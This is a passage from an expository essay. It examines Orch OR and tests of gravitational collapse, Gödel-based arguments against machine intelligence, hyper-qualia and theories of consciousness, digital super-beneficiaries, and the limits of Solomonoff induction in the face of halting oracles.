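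The main difficulty is that the brain is warm and wet. Molecules that bump into a superposition carry away information about it, and the superposition then behaves like an ordinary mixture of possibilities. This effect is called decoherence. In 2000, Max Tegmark calculated that it would take about 10^−13 seconds in a microtubule and 10^−20 seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. Even the microtubule's time is more than a hundred billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

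Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model, with charges in superposition over much larger distances than Orch OR requires. After correcting for this, they calculated that the superposition would last between 10^−5 and 10^−4 seconds. Orch OR needs it to last at least 250 times longer, so they also suggested how ordered water and charged particles around the microtubules might protect it. Nobody has observed a superposition of the required size and duration in a living brain.

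Experiments can also test whether microtubules matter to consciousness. In 2024, researchers at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and found that the rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This is some evidence that the gas acts partly on microtubules. It isn't evidence of a quantum process, because a drug could affect microtubules, and through them neurons, by ordinary chemistry.

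### Looking for collapse underground

Physicists have tested one version of gravitational collapse without experimenting on brains. In Diósi's equations for this collapse, every particle jiggles slightly at random. Charged particles give off radiation when they jiggle, so ordinary matter should glow very faintly. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, including Diósi, explain what the searches for this radiation have established in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026).

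The strength of the predicted radiation depends on a length, *R*₀, over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. Some spreading is necessary, because a mass concentrated at a point would make *E* infinite and collapse instantaneous. Penrose suggested using the actual quantum spread of the atomic nuclei, which in a cold germanium crystal is about 5 × 10^−12 metres. The radiation is proportional to 1/*R*₀³, so a small *R*₀ makes it much stronger.

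The team ran a shielded germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy for about 62 days. By their formula, they should have recorded about 140,000 detections if Penrose's value of *R*₀ were correct. They recorded 576, compared with the 506 they expected from ordinary radioactivity. They concluded in 2021 that *R*₀ must be greater than 5.4 × 10^−11 metres, about eleven times Penrose's value. Researchers using XENONnT, a detector built to look for dark matter, have since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10^−10 metres.

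These results rule out Diósi's equations with Penrose's choice of *R*₀, but not with a larger *R*₀. They also don't test the formula τ = ħ/*E*. Penrose has proposed no equations for the collapse, so his theory predicts no particular radiation. Curceanu and colleagues also warn against dismissing the results by appealing to an unspecified modification, because a modified theory must make its own predictions. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) describes one such rival, which the radiation searches don't test, and proposes experiments with superposed masses instead.

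A direct test of the formula would be to put a small mirror into a superposition of two positions and measure how long the superposition lasts. Penrose and three colleagues proposed this in 2003, but nobody has yet isolated a mirror well enough from heat and other disturbances to run the test. If such superpositions lasted much longer than ħ/*E*, the formula would be wrong, and Orch OR would lose its mechanism.

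Confirming the formula would not show that brains hypercompute. In Diósi's version, the outcome of each collapse is random, and an ordinary computer can calculate the probabilities. Penrose's argument requires outcomes that are neither computable nor merely random, and that help mathematicians recognise truths. No experiment could show from the outcomes alone that they are uncomputable, because every finite list of outcomes is computable. Physicists can test the collapse, the microtubules and the duration of the superposition, but they would need a well-supported theory to conclude that the outcomes are uncomputable.

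### Two recent papers about cognition

Weerawarana and Braun (2025), in *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications*, extend the claim far beyond mathematics. They use Hamkins and Lewis's infinite machines to describe neural networks. In one section, they assert that human problem-solving, intuitive decisions, language and fine motor control are all forms of hypercomputation. They rely mainly on Penrose, and add that these activities are so closely tied to conscious thought that they probably use the same uncomputable mechanism.

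The paper misstates Gödel's theorem as showing that people can prove truths that are "not derivable within any formal system". Gödel showed that each consistent system leaves some truth unproved, but another system can always prove that truth, if only by taking it as an axiom. The appeal to consciousness also fails, because people add numbers consciously and addition is computable. To show that language or motor control is hypercomputation, Weerawarana and Braun would have to name a function that people can compute and no Turing machine can. Pointing to the difficulty of metaphor and context doesn't identify such a function, and language models on ordinary computers already handle both.

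Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also conclude that machines will never have human-level general intelligence, but they regard the mind as entirely physical and explicitly don't claim that the brain does anything uncomputable. They dispute the argument that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does because the brain is a physical system and a quantum computer can simulate any physical system.

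They correctly reply that the second premise is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the exact equations and starting state for roughly 10^26 particles and the brain's surroundings, which nobody could ever obtain. Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain. On the scale of possibility used earlier, their point is that physics may allow a simulated brain that nobody could build.

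Landgrebe and Smith's positive argument is that intelligence deals with processes that are not ergodic, meaning that averages over time can differ from averages over all possible cases. They give the example of a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5%, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. They argue that a machine trained on past data can't cope with such a world because the future won't resemble the data.

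This is a real problem for machine learning, but it doesn't show that intelligent machines are impossible. An AI doesn't have to copy a brain particle by particle, just as an aeroplane doesn't have to copy a bird. People also learn from the past, yet Landgrebe and Smith say that brains cope with unfamiliar situations. If one physical system can do this, they need to explain why no engineered one could. A lack of equations for the brain doesn't explain it, since evolution produced brains without equations.

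Landgrebe and Smith criticise the benchmarks that AI companies use to show progress, partly because test questions leak into training data. They grant that faulty benchmarks can't prove their thesis, but they also predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, six weeks after the date on their paper, is a clear counterexample in mathematics, since nobody had a proof for any model to memorise. Their prediction made no exception for mathematics, though they could answer that it is a tidy domain, unlike a conversation or a street.

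### From undecidable physics to "not a simulation"

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply Gödel's theorem to the universe. They suppose that physicists will one day write the final theory of quantum gravity as a consistent formal system with finitely many axioms, rich enough to include arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, such a theory cannot prove every true statement in its own language. Faizal and colleagues identify the unprovable truths with physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They conclude that nature must contain a "non-algorithmic" source of truth. Every simulation follows an algorithm, so they consider the idea that we live in one "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

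Evan Redden replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that they confuse proving facts about a system with running it. He uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of squares, each alive or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. The game can imitate any Turing machine, so no program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. A laptop can still work out the next step of any pattern, because doing so doesn't require knowing whether the pattern will settle down.

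Redden is not a specialist in logic or quantum gravity and wrote his reply as a personal project, but it identifies a real gap. To show that no computer could run the universe, Faizal and colleagues would need a physical process that depends on the answer to an undecidable question. They cite undecidable problems in physics, including the spectral gap, but the proofs of undecidability concern idealised systems of unlimited size. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) draws a distinction similar to Redden's, arguing that Gödel's theorems are about reasoning inside formal systems, whereas the breakdown of general relativity inside black holes is about our models of spacetime.

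The paper also gives no derivation connecting Gödel's sentences, which are statements about whole numbers, to black holes. It misapplies a theorem by Gregory Chaitin as well. Chaitin proved that a formal system can't show any particular string of symbols to be more complex than a certain limit, where complexity means the length of the shortest program that prints the string. Faizal and colleagues take this to mean that every sufficiently complex sentence is undecidable. But if *s* is an enormously long random number, the sentence "*s* = *s*" is about as complex as *s*, and its proof is trivial.

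Their conclusion wouldn't follow even if physics were uncomputable, because that would show only that no Turing machine is simulating us. Wei Dai imagines richer universes that contain halting oracles, where someone might be able to simulate uncomputable physics. But Redden's reply doesn't show that the universe is computable, let alone that it is a simulation.

Faizal and colleagues explicitly rely on Lucas and Penrose for the claim that people can grasp truths that no algorithm can reach. Their argument about the universe therefore depends on the disputed premise about human self-knowledge.

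### What AI proofs show

Penrose and his supporters often appeal to the insight with which mathematicians discover proofs. Until recently, computers seemed to lack it. Alpöge and Claude then proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17 million lines of the proof as correct.

Claude runs on ordinary computers, so whatever it contributed was computable. A defender of Penrose could say that Alpöge, who guided the work, supplied the uncomputable part. That argument is harder to make about the proof that settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, because OpenAI's AI generated it. These results are strong evidence against the idea that discovering deep mathematics requires something no computer can do.

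These results don't refute the argument from Gödel's theorem, which implies only that every sound program misses some truth that people can recognise, not that computers would fail at the Riemann hypothesis. Lean is also a formal system and, if consistent, can't prove its own Gödel sentence. Nor has anyone solved the halting problem. The Riemann proof settles only one case of it, the 744-state machine in the earlier test set.

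The way AI finds proofs weakens one part of Lucas's case. He assumed that a machine prints the theorems of a single consistent system. The logician Solomon Feferman objected that mathematicians don't work like that, since they combine guesses, analogies and inspiration. Nor does a language model, which makes mistakes, tries again and uses Lean to check the result. Its raw output therefore isn't a consistent system to which Gödel's theorem would apply. Turing anticipated this in 1947, when he said that if a machine "is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

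*Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book in which Bringsjord takes the other side, argues that only a mathematical proof could show that cognition is uncomputable. Since no such proof is generally accepted, it concludes that there is no logical reason why AI shouldn't eventually match human intelligence. This argument is fair, but the absence of a proof doesn't establish that cognition is computable.

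Supporters of Lucas and Penrose could still look for evidence by giving mathematicians the test proposed for the visitors' device and having them rely on insight alone. The mathematicians would have to be consistently right about machines that no AI can settle. So far the results point the other way, since people are already using AI to settle machines they had been unable to settle themselves.

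## Assessing claims about experiences beyond the human range

If mathematicians claim special insight into which programs stop, we can check some of their answers. We can't check claims about experience against known answers in the same way. But the claim that a future mind has hyper-qualia could mean several things, some much easier to test than others.

| Claim about a future mind | What we could observe | What would remain open |
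|---|---|---|
| It discriminates more finely | It reliably tells apart lights, sounds or smells that no human can | Whether it experiences the difference, and how |
| It has new kinds of experience | People who acquire a new sense or brain state report something unlike anything they knew | Whether a mind that was never human has anything similar |
| Its experiences are more intense | It gives up more of other things to get or avoid them | Whether it feels more than we do or just cares less about the other things |
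| Its experiences are more unified | It uses many features of a scene together where we have to take them in turn | Whether a single experience contains them all |
| Its experiences matter more morally | Nothing that settles the matter by itself | Which moral theory is right, as well as everything above |

### Extra colours

The human eye normally has three types of cone cell, so it reduces any light to three numbers. Two physically different lights look identical if they produce the same three numbers, which is how a screen can imitate yellow by mixing red and green. An animal with a fourth type of cone gets a fourth number and may be able to tell such lights apart.

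Hummingbirds have a fourth type of cone cell, which responds to ultraviolet. In an experiment with wild hummingbirds in Colorado, reported in 2020, Mary Caswell Stoddard and colleagues put a lamp of one colour beside a feeder of sugar water and a lamp of another colour beside plain water, and regularly swapped the positions. The birds learned to go to the lamp beside the sugar water, even when one lamp was green and the other was green mixed with ultraviolet, which look the same to people.

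Some women also have four types of cone, because they carry the gene for a slightly altered pigment on one of their two X chromosomes. In 2010, Gabriele Jordan and colleagues tested 24 carriers of one such variant, partly by asking them to distinguish a pure orange light from mixtures of red and green. For people with ordinary colour vision, some mixture always matches the orange. Only one of the 24 women behaved on every test as if she had a fourth dimension of colour. So extra receptors don't guarantee finer discrimination. Mantis shrimps have about twelve types of colour receptor, but they distinguish neighbouring wavelengths less well than we do.

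These experiments show that someone can make extra distinctions, but not what those distinctions are like to experience. The woman who passed might see a colour that nobody else has seen, or she might see one light as a slightly redder orange than the other. We can't find out by imagining it either, as Thomas Nagel argued in his 1974 essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Someone who imagines hanging upside down and catching insects learns only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat.

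A new experience is easier to learn about if a human has it. In 2025, James Fong and colleagues used a laser to stimulate almost only the middle type of cone in the eye. Ordinary light can't do this because the three types of cone respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths. Five people saw a blue-green so saturated that they had to add white before it matched the purest natural light. The vision scientist John Barbur objected that this was a more saturated green, not a new colour. People may disagree about whether an experience differs in kind or only in degree, even when those who had it can compare it with their other experiences.

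### Intensity without a common unit

In the 1950s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to give numbers to the strength of their sensations. He found that the ratings roughly followed

rating = *k* × (stimulus)^*a*,

with *a* at about 0.33 for brightness and 3.5 for electric shocks. Doubling the light therefore raises the rating by about a quarter, whereas doubling the current multiplies it by about 11. This compares a person's sensations with one another. But *k* depends on which numbers the person likes to use, so it can't tell us whether one person's shock hurts more than another's.

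We also can't tell from a mind's choices how intense its experiences are. If it accepts a minute of pain in return for ten minutes of pleasure, we learn how it weighs the two. But if all its pleasures and pains became a thousand times as intense, it could still make the same choices. We have some reason to assume that other people's experiences are about as intense as ours, because their brains are similar, but a digital mind might have nothing like a human brain.

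We also cannot assume that a more intelligent mind feels more intensely. Pearce points out that our most intense experiences, such as agony and blind panic, are among the earliest to have evolved, while abstract thought in language hardly feels like anything.

### Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence

David Pearce predicts new kinds of experience, along with greater intensity and unity. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce (2020) defines "full-spectrum superintelligence" as requiring mastery of "both the subjective and formal properties of mind". He calls this "Turing plus Shulgin", after Alexander Shulgin, a chemist who made psychedelic drugs and tried them himself. By this definition, a machine that could prove any theorem but had never felt anything would lack general intelligence, because it couldn't understand a basic feature of the world. Pearce's slides, *Full-Spectrum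 Superintelligence*, propose combining digital AI, brain implants and genetically rewritten biological minds.

The slides suggest that there are billions, perhaps quadrillions, of unexplored kinds of consciousness, as different from one another as waking is from dreaming. Their evidence is that stimulating groups of brain cells that differ only slightly can produce very different experiences, such as a colour, a snatch of music or the feeling that everything is hilarious. This is good evidence that brains can have experiences that never arise in ordinary life, but it doesn't support any particular number of kinds of consciousness, and all the known examples come from evolved brains.

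#### The binding problem

Different groups of neurons respond to an object's colour, edges and movement, but we see one moving object. The binding problem is to explain how this happens. Pearce argues that separate neurons couldn't form a single mind even if each had some minimal experience of its own, just as the people of China don't form a single mind however much they communicate.

Some brain injuries partly undo binding. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia can't see motion. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, Pearce imagines a grazing animal with both conditions. It would see one lion, a little nearer each time, instead of a pride charging at it. Binding is useful, so natural selection would favour it.

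Pearce looks for the explanation in quantum mechanics, where a superposition is one state, not a collection of separate ones. He also supposes that physics describes only the structure of the world, and that the world is made of experience. A superposition that spanned several neurons would then be a single experience. He accepts critics' calculations that superpositions in a warm brain are very short-lived, so each experience would last less than a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds).

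A digital computer keeps each bit in a definite state, separate from the others. He concludes that such machines have no unified experience and, in the words of the slides, "can never wake up", though he allows that advanced quantum computers might. He doesn't claim that brains are halting oracles, and he criticises Penrose and Hameroff for relying on uncomputable mathematics.

Pearce claims that unified experience gives brains practical abilities. In 2012, he wrote that finding a way through a hostile environment would leave the fastest classical supercomputer "grinding away until Doomsday". Driverless cars now carry passengers through city traffic using ordinary computers. This is evidence that such tasks don't require unified experience. It doesn't show that the cars feel anything.

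Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that computers could be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace someone's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. If the person's experience of red turned into green along the way, the surgeons could switch back and forth between two nearby stages. The colours would flip, but the person wouldn't notice, because everything that controls thought and speech would work as before. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he expects the finished silicon brain to have the original experiences. A defender of quantum binding can answer that no ordinary chip could do everything a neuron does. The argument also covers only machines that match a human brain, so we can't use it to assess claims about experiences beyond the human range.

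*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends the possibility of computer consciousness in a different way. It accepts that quantum physics might matter to consciousness, but argues that anyone who says so should specify the physical structure that a simulation would lack. Pearce does specify one, and he has proposed an experiment to find it.

### What the interferometry test would reach

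Qualia Computing's *Schrödinger’s Neurons* (2016) records a conference talk on the experiment, which has four steps:

1. Grow a network of living neurons in a dish and train it to recognise several objects.
2. Record which neurons fire together when it recognises each one.
3. Look for superpositions of those neurons that last less than a femtosecond, using interferometry, which detects a superposition by the interference between its parts.
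4. Check whether the superpositions involve exactly the neurons found in step 2.

Pearce's theory has a clearer condition for failure than most theories of consciousness. He says it is false if there are no such superpositions, or if they involve irrelevant neurons.

He also says nobody can do the experiment yet. The record described by Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, shows how far off it is. They sent sodium particles, each about 8 nanometres wide and containing more than 7,000 atoms, through three gratings made of laser light. The position of each particle was spread over more than ten times its own width. To rule out an ordinary shadow pattern, they varied the power of the middle laser and found that the contrast of the bands changed as quantum mechanics predicts. The particles came from a source at 77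 K (−196°C) and crossed a near-perfect vacuum. A neuron's cell body, if 10 micrometres wide, weighs nearly two billion times as much as one of these particles, and it would have to stay warm, wet and alive. Pedalino and colleagues think a hundredfold increase in mass is conceivable.

Standard quantum mechanics already predicts brief superpositions in any warm object, so finding them in neurons would only confirm that the theory applies there too. The match in step 4 would be much more surprising, and good evidence that quantum states in the brain vary with what the brain recognises. It wouldn't show that those states are experiences, since nobody knows whether a dish of neurons has any.

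The experiment also wouldn't show that computers lack unified experience. Computer chips contain brief superpositions too, but Pearce regards them as irrelevant to the program. Even checking whether they are irrelevant would require repeating the experiment on a chip while it recognised objects. His prediction of countless unexplored kinds of consciousness doesn't depend on the result, because brains could have them even if binding involves no quantum effects. The prediction therefore passes the removal test, but this also means the experiment can't support it.

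### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

With a reliable theory of consciousness, we could measure how a future mind works and calculate what it experiences. *Falsification and consciousness* (Kleiner and Hoel, 2020) proves that such a theory is hard to test.

A test compares two things. The theory makes a prediction from internal data, such as a brain scan. The experimenter separately infers the experience from what the subject says or does. For a set of data *o*, the theory fails if

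inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*),

which means that the inferred experience is not among those the theory predicts. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Take a system that reports seeing red, and a theory that predicts from its internal workings that it sees red.
2. Replace it with a system that gives the same report but works so differently inside that the theory predicts an incompatible experience, or none.
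3. The report hasn't changed, so the experimenter must infer the same experience as before.
4. The prediction has changed, so it disagrees with the inference in at least one of the two cases.
5. If such a replacement exists for every possible report, then either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a whole. It predicts that a network whose signals only move forwards is not conscious. But a network with loops can be "unfolded" into a forward-only one that gives the same outputs.

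A theorist could rule out any mismatch between predictions and reports by defining consciousness as whatever a system can report. The two would then change together in every experiment. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the report data completely determine the data used for prediction, a theory is either already false or impossible to falsify. A testable theory's predictions must depend partly, but not completely, on reports.

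Other sciences don't usually have this problem. Physicists can calculate a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules, then check it with a thermometer. In consciousness research, brain scans and reports both record the physical system, and no instrument measures experience itself.

Researchers could decide to trust only human reports. Kleiner and Hoel object that an animal's behaviour would then not count as evidence, even if it acted as though in pain. They add that magnetic stimulation might change the internal data without changing the report, so the problem could arise within a single human brain. The restriction also doesn't help with hyper-qualia, because a theory tested only on people would have to be extrapolated to minds unlike ours, much as physicists have to extrapolate known physics to describe the inside of a black hole.

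Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that changing a system's internal structure needn't change the prediction. Two networks can have different numbers of hidden neurons and give the same output for every input. A theory based only on the roles of internal states, not on how the hardware encodes them, makes the same prediction for both. Ganesh argues that no damaging replacement exists for a broad class of such theories.

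Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, replies that a criticism of this kind avoids one half of the dilemma by accepting the other. If the prediction changes only when the inference does, no experiment can find a mismatch between them. This seems right for theories that depend only on inputs and outputs. A theory that also depends on the steps in between makes a stronger claim, but a system that reaches the same outputs by different steps could then refute it.

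### Applying the dilemma to language models

Hoel uses the dilemma to argue that today's language models aren't conscious. He compares a model with two replacements that would give the same outputs: a network with a single hidden layer, and a lookup table that lists the response to every possible input. If a theory counts the language model as conscious because of a feature that the replacements lack, the replacements refute it. If it counts all three as conscious, it depends only on their outputs and is untestable. He concludes that no informative, falsifiable theory could count the model as conscious.

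Hoel thinks this disproof doesn't apply to people because they learn continually. Every experience may change a person's brain, so a fixed table can't replace the brain. A language model in use has fixed connections and processes the earlier conversation again each time it replies, which Hoel counts as using an external memory. The disproof wouldn't apply to a model that kept learning, though that wouldn't make the model conscious.

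The lookup table is a weak point. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 fragments, far more than the number of bits the observable universe could hold by Lloyd's estimate, so the table, though finite, could not physically exist. The original argument concerns systems that could "in principle" appear in an experiment, and a defender has to read that phrase very generously to include the table. Hoel suggests that engineers might be able to convert a small enough language model into a lookup table, but the result wouldn't automatically apply to a large model.

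The last step of the disproof also assumes, as he openly states, that a scientifically informative theory of consciousness exists. Without that assumption, a machine could be conscious even though no testable theory could imply that it was.

The dilemma is at least a good reason not to rely on an AI's own account of hyper-qualia. Engineers could train a quite different system to give an identical account, and we couldn't tell from the words alone which of the two, if either, had the experience.

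### Super-beneficiaries

Claims about superhuman experience matter most when people use them to decide who should get what. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe "super-beneficiaries", minds that would gain far more welfare than a human from the same resources. The philosopher Robert Nozick had objected to utilitarianism in 1974 by imagining a similar being, the "utility monster", which enjoys everything so much more than we do that utilitarians would have to give it whatever we have. Shulman and Bostrom think that such beings could actually exist as digital minds.

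If welfare adds up, we can write the total as

*W* = *N* × *s* × *t* × *q*,

where *N* is the number of minds, *s* is how many hours each one experiences per hour on the clock, *t* is how many clock hours they run for, and *q* is the average welfare in an experienced hour. A thousand copies of a mind running at 100 times human speed would live through 100,000 years in each calendar year. Someone could check *N*, *s* and *t* by inspecting the computers, and none of them requires a machine that does more than a Turing machine.

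How much welfare a mind gets from a given amount of energy depends more on the energy it needs for each experienced hour than on its speed, since a mind that runs twice as fast may use twice the power. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 72,000 joules an hour. A digital mind that needed a tenth of that energy for each experienced hour would get ten hours of experience from the energy a brain uses in one.

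All this assumes that the programs have experiences. If Pearce is right about digital computers, the programs have no unified subject that could benefit, however many copies run. Philosophers also disagree about whether two identical copies running in step have twice as much experience as one.

The remaining factor, *q*, could rise without any hyper-qualia. Engineers might design minds that spend most of their time in states people reach only on their best days. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, more speculatively, that digital minds could also feel pleasures beyond any human's. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating could improve those chances as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and designers could correct the imbalance.

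This is a reasonable argument that human pleasure isn't the greatest possible, but it assumes that stronger feelings go with stronger behaviour, and it gives no value for *q*. Anyone who claims that a digital mind feels a thousand times as much pleasure as we do needs a unit that nobody has defined. The case for super-beneficiaries doesn't need that claim. If we set *q* at the level of a good human day, large enough values of *N* and *s* still give an enormous total, so rejecting hyper-qualia is not enough to answer Shulman and Bostrom.

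Whether the total should decide who gets the resources is a moral question. Total utilitarians think it should, but people who believe everyone has a right to a fair share may disagree. Shulman and Bostrom also describe "super-patients", minds whose interests would count for more than equally strong human interests because the minds had a higher moral status. No measurement of experience could establish that a mind had this higher status, because that depends on what gives any being moral status.

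They point out that a compromise might require little sacrifice. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans kept 0.01%, a total utilitarian would lose only about a ten-thousandth of the best possible outcome, however large *q* turned out to be. If digital minds made the economy many thousands of times larger, humans could still be much richer than they are today.

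## Giving a probability to a claim no test can settle

Wei Dai's *is induction unformalizable?* (2005) describes a device like the visitors'. In the story, aliens announce that some laws of physics are uncomputable and offer to sell us halting oracles, sealed boxes that each answer one question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. Many people want to buy one, but the AI in charge of protecting Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. Its designers gave it a prior that covers only computable universes, so it announces that the probability of a halting oracle is zero and that the sample has been right by pure chance.

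Dai points out that people wouldn't reason like this. Most would start out very doubtful and become less so as the box kept being right. But evidence can't change a prior of exactly zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero.

In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) considers someone who starts by treating every fraction of black ravens, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After they see *n* ravens, all black, the probability that the next *k* will also be black is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1). After 1,000 black ravens, the next one is almost certain to be black, but the chance that the next million all will be is only 0.1%. The probability that every raven in an endless series is black stays at zero, because a fraction of exactly 1 started with a probability of zero. Hutter avoids this by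 giving every computable fraction, including 1, a positive prior.

### Why Solomonoff induction leaves out the oracle

The AI's prior comes from Solomonoff induction, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out in detail. It treats everything we observe as a string of 0s and 1s. Each hypothesis is a program that gives a probability to every possible string. If the shortest version of program *i* is *K*\_i bits long, a standard choice of starting weight is *w*\_i = 2^−*K*\_i. The overall probability of observing the string *x* is then

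ξ(*x*) = Σ *w*\_i μ\_i(*x*),

where μ\_i(*x*) is the probability that program *i* gives to *x*. To predict the next bit, we compare ξ for *x* followed by 0 with ξ for *x* followed by 1.

Suppose the string so far is 0101… for 20 bits. A program for a fair coin gives it a probability of 2^−20, while a program that alternates 0 and 1 gives it a probability of 1. If the alternating program is 10 bits longer, it starts with about a thousandth of the coin program's weight and has about a thousand times the coin program's weight after the 20 bits.

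A halting oracle that answered questions about every program in turn would produce an endless string that no program can generate. Every hypothesis in the mixture therefore gives the complete string a probability of zero, and so does the mixture. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (Lang, 2025) openly states the assumption behind this, that our world is computed, and derives the preference for simple hypotheses from it.

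But the AI in the story should have concluded that the box contained a very good ordinary program, not that its right answers were due to chance. The sample contained only finitely many answers, so some programs in the mixture would have predicted them all correctly. As the right answers accumulated, the weight would shift to those programs.

It is also odd for the AI to deny that hypercomputers exist. No Turing machine can calculate the predictions of Solomonoff induction, so an AI that used the method exactly would itself be a hypercomputer. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value but, as Sterkenburg explains, there is no guarantee that each estimate is better than the last. An AI that used an approximation would no longer be able to learn every computable pattern.

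### A stronger class of machines

Extending the prior to programs that can consult a halting oracle would give the aliens' claim a positive probability, but Dai saw that the same problem would then arise for more powerful boxes. A second group of aliens might sell boxes that decide which of these new programs stop, and the extended prior would give their claim a probability of zero.

Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows why this problem recurs. For any computable predictor, one can build a string one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The string is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg notes that the same construction works for predictors that use a halting oracle, and at each higher level, so no predictor can learn every pattern at its own level.

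Randomness partly solves this problem. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) describes an oracle that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that use the oracle. It may answer at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Among the predictors that use such an oracle, one does as well as any other up to a fixed margin. This removes the mismatch between the predictor and its hypotheses, but the class still excludes stronger devices, so Dai's objection remains.

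Dai had tried to cover all the levels of halting oracles at once by measuring an object's complexity by its shortest description in set theory, whether or not anyone could compute the object from that description. This works for every level he had considered, but it still excludes a device that could tell whether any given statement of set theory is true, because set theory can't define which of its own statements are true.

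Dai later described a more general obstacle in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). For any prior P over the whole numbers, he considers the smallest number to which P gives a probability below some tiny threshold, such as 10^−1,000,000 (his own threshold was far smaller). That phrase is a short description of the number, so if things with short descriptions deserve a reasonable probability, P has given this number far too little. The argument works against every P that anyone can define.

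A reader of Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked why such a number should get more probability if its description may not let anyone calculate it. Dai answered that we can't rule out someone using uncomputable physics to build a device that finds it. That seems a fair reason not to give the number zero probability, but a weak reason to give it much. The paradox shows that no single prior can give adequate probability to everything we can describe, but it doesn't force us to give zero to a particular claim we have already thought of.

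### How much the zero costs

In the 2009 discussion, Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff induction doesn't need to assume a computable universe. Its purpose is to predict as well as any computable method. If a person's reasoning about the box is computable, a program that reasons the same way is already in the mixture, even if the reasoning is about uncomputable things.

The proof takes two lines. To score a predictor, charge it log₂(1/*p*) bits whenever it gave probability *p* to what happened. It then loses one bit for a fifty-fifty guess and almost nothing for a confident correct one. Every term in the sum for ξ(*x*) is positive or zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one term:

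ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*\_i μ\_i(*x*).

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of program *i* by at most log₂(1/*w*\_i), which is *K*\_i bits. If a 500-bit program predicts the box the same way a person does, the mixture's total loss will never exceed that person's by more than 500 bits, even after a trillion answers. The bound holds for every string, computable or not.

Dai accepted the bound but doubted that it covered everything we want from a prior. He imagined someone with a hypercomputer who works out which bit the mixture assigns the higher probability and then supplies the other one. A rival who always guessed 0 could make arbitrarily many more correct guesses than the mixture. Yudkowsky answered that the mixture's probabilities would approach 50%, so its total loss would exceed a coin-tosser's by only a finite amount, even though each guess was wrong. He also thought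 it unfair to judge a method by its performance against an adversary that can predict it perfectly.

So Dai looked for a game without an adversary. The bits are a run of 1s, a single 0, a vastly longer run of 1s, another 0 and so on, and the lengths of the runs grow like the busy beaver numbers. In each round, a player can take a sure payment of 2^−100 or bet on a 0, which pays 1 if it comes. Someone who knows how the bits arise can see that the sure payment is the better choice in every round after the first few. The mixture gives too much probability to a 0 at any place that is easy to describe, such as twice the length of the last run. A player who relied on it would keep making losing bets at those places.

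The example shows that a bound on prediction losses doesn't automatically limit losses from decisions. But each mistake loses only 2^−100, so it would take more than 10^30 of them to lose one unit, and the runs would soon last longer than the universe. Yudkowsky had asked for a natural case in which the method does badly, and this one is still very unlike ordinary life.

### A sheet of omega's digits

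In a harder version of the story, the aliens sell a sheet of paper. They say that it shows the first thousand binary digits of Chaitin's omega, a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined in the 1970s. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) gives the formula

Ω = Σ 2^−|*p*|,

where the sum covers every program *p* that stops and |*p*| is its length in bits. The programs are in a code in which none is the beginning of another. Omega is then the probability that a universal machine will stop if coin tosses supply its program.

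The first *n* binary digits of omega are enough to determine which programs of up to *n* bits halt. Suppose omega begins 0.101 in binary, so it lies between 0.625 and 0.75. We run all programs side by side and add 2^−|*p*| whenever a program *p* of |*p*| bits stops. Once the total reaches 0.625, no other program of three bits or fewer can ever stop, because it would add at least 0.125 and take the total past omega.

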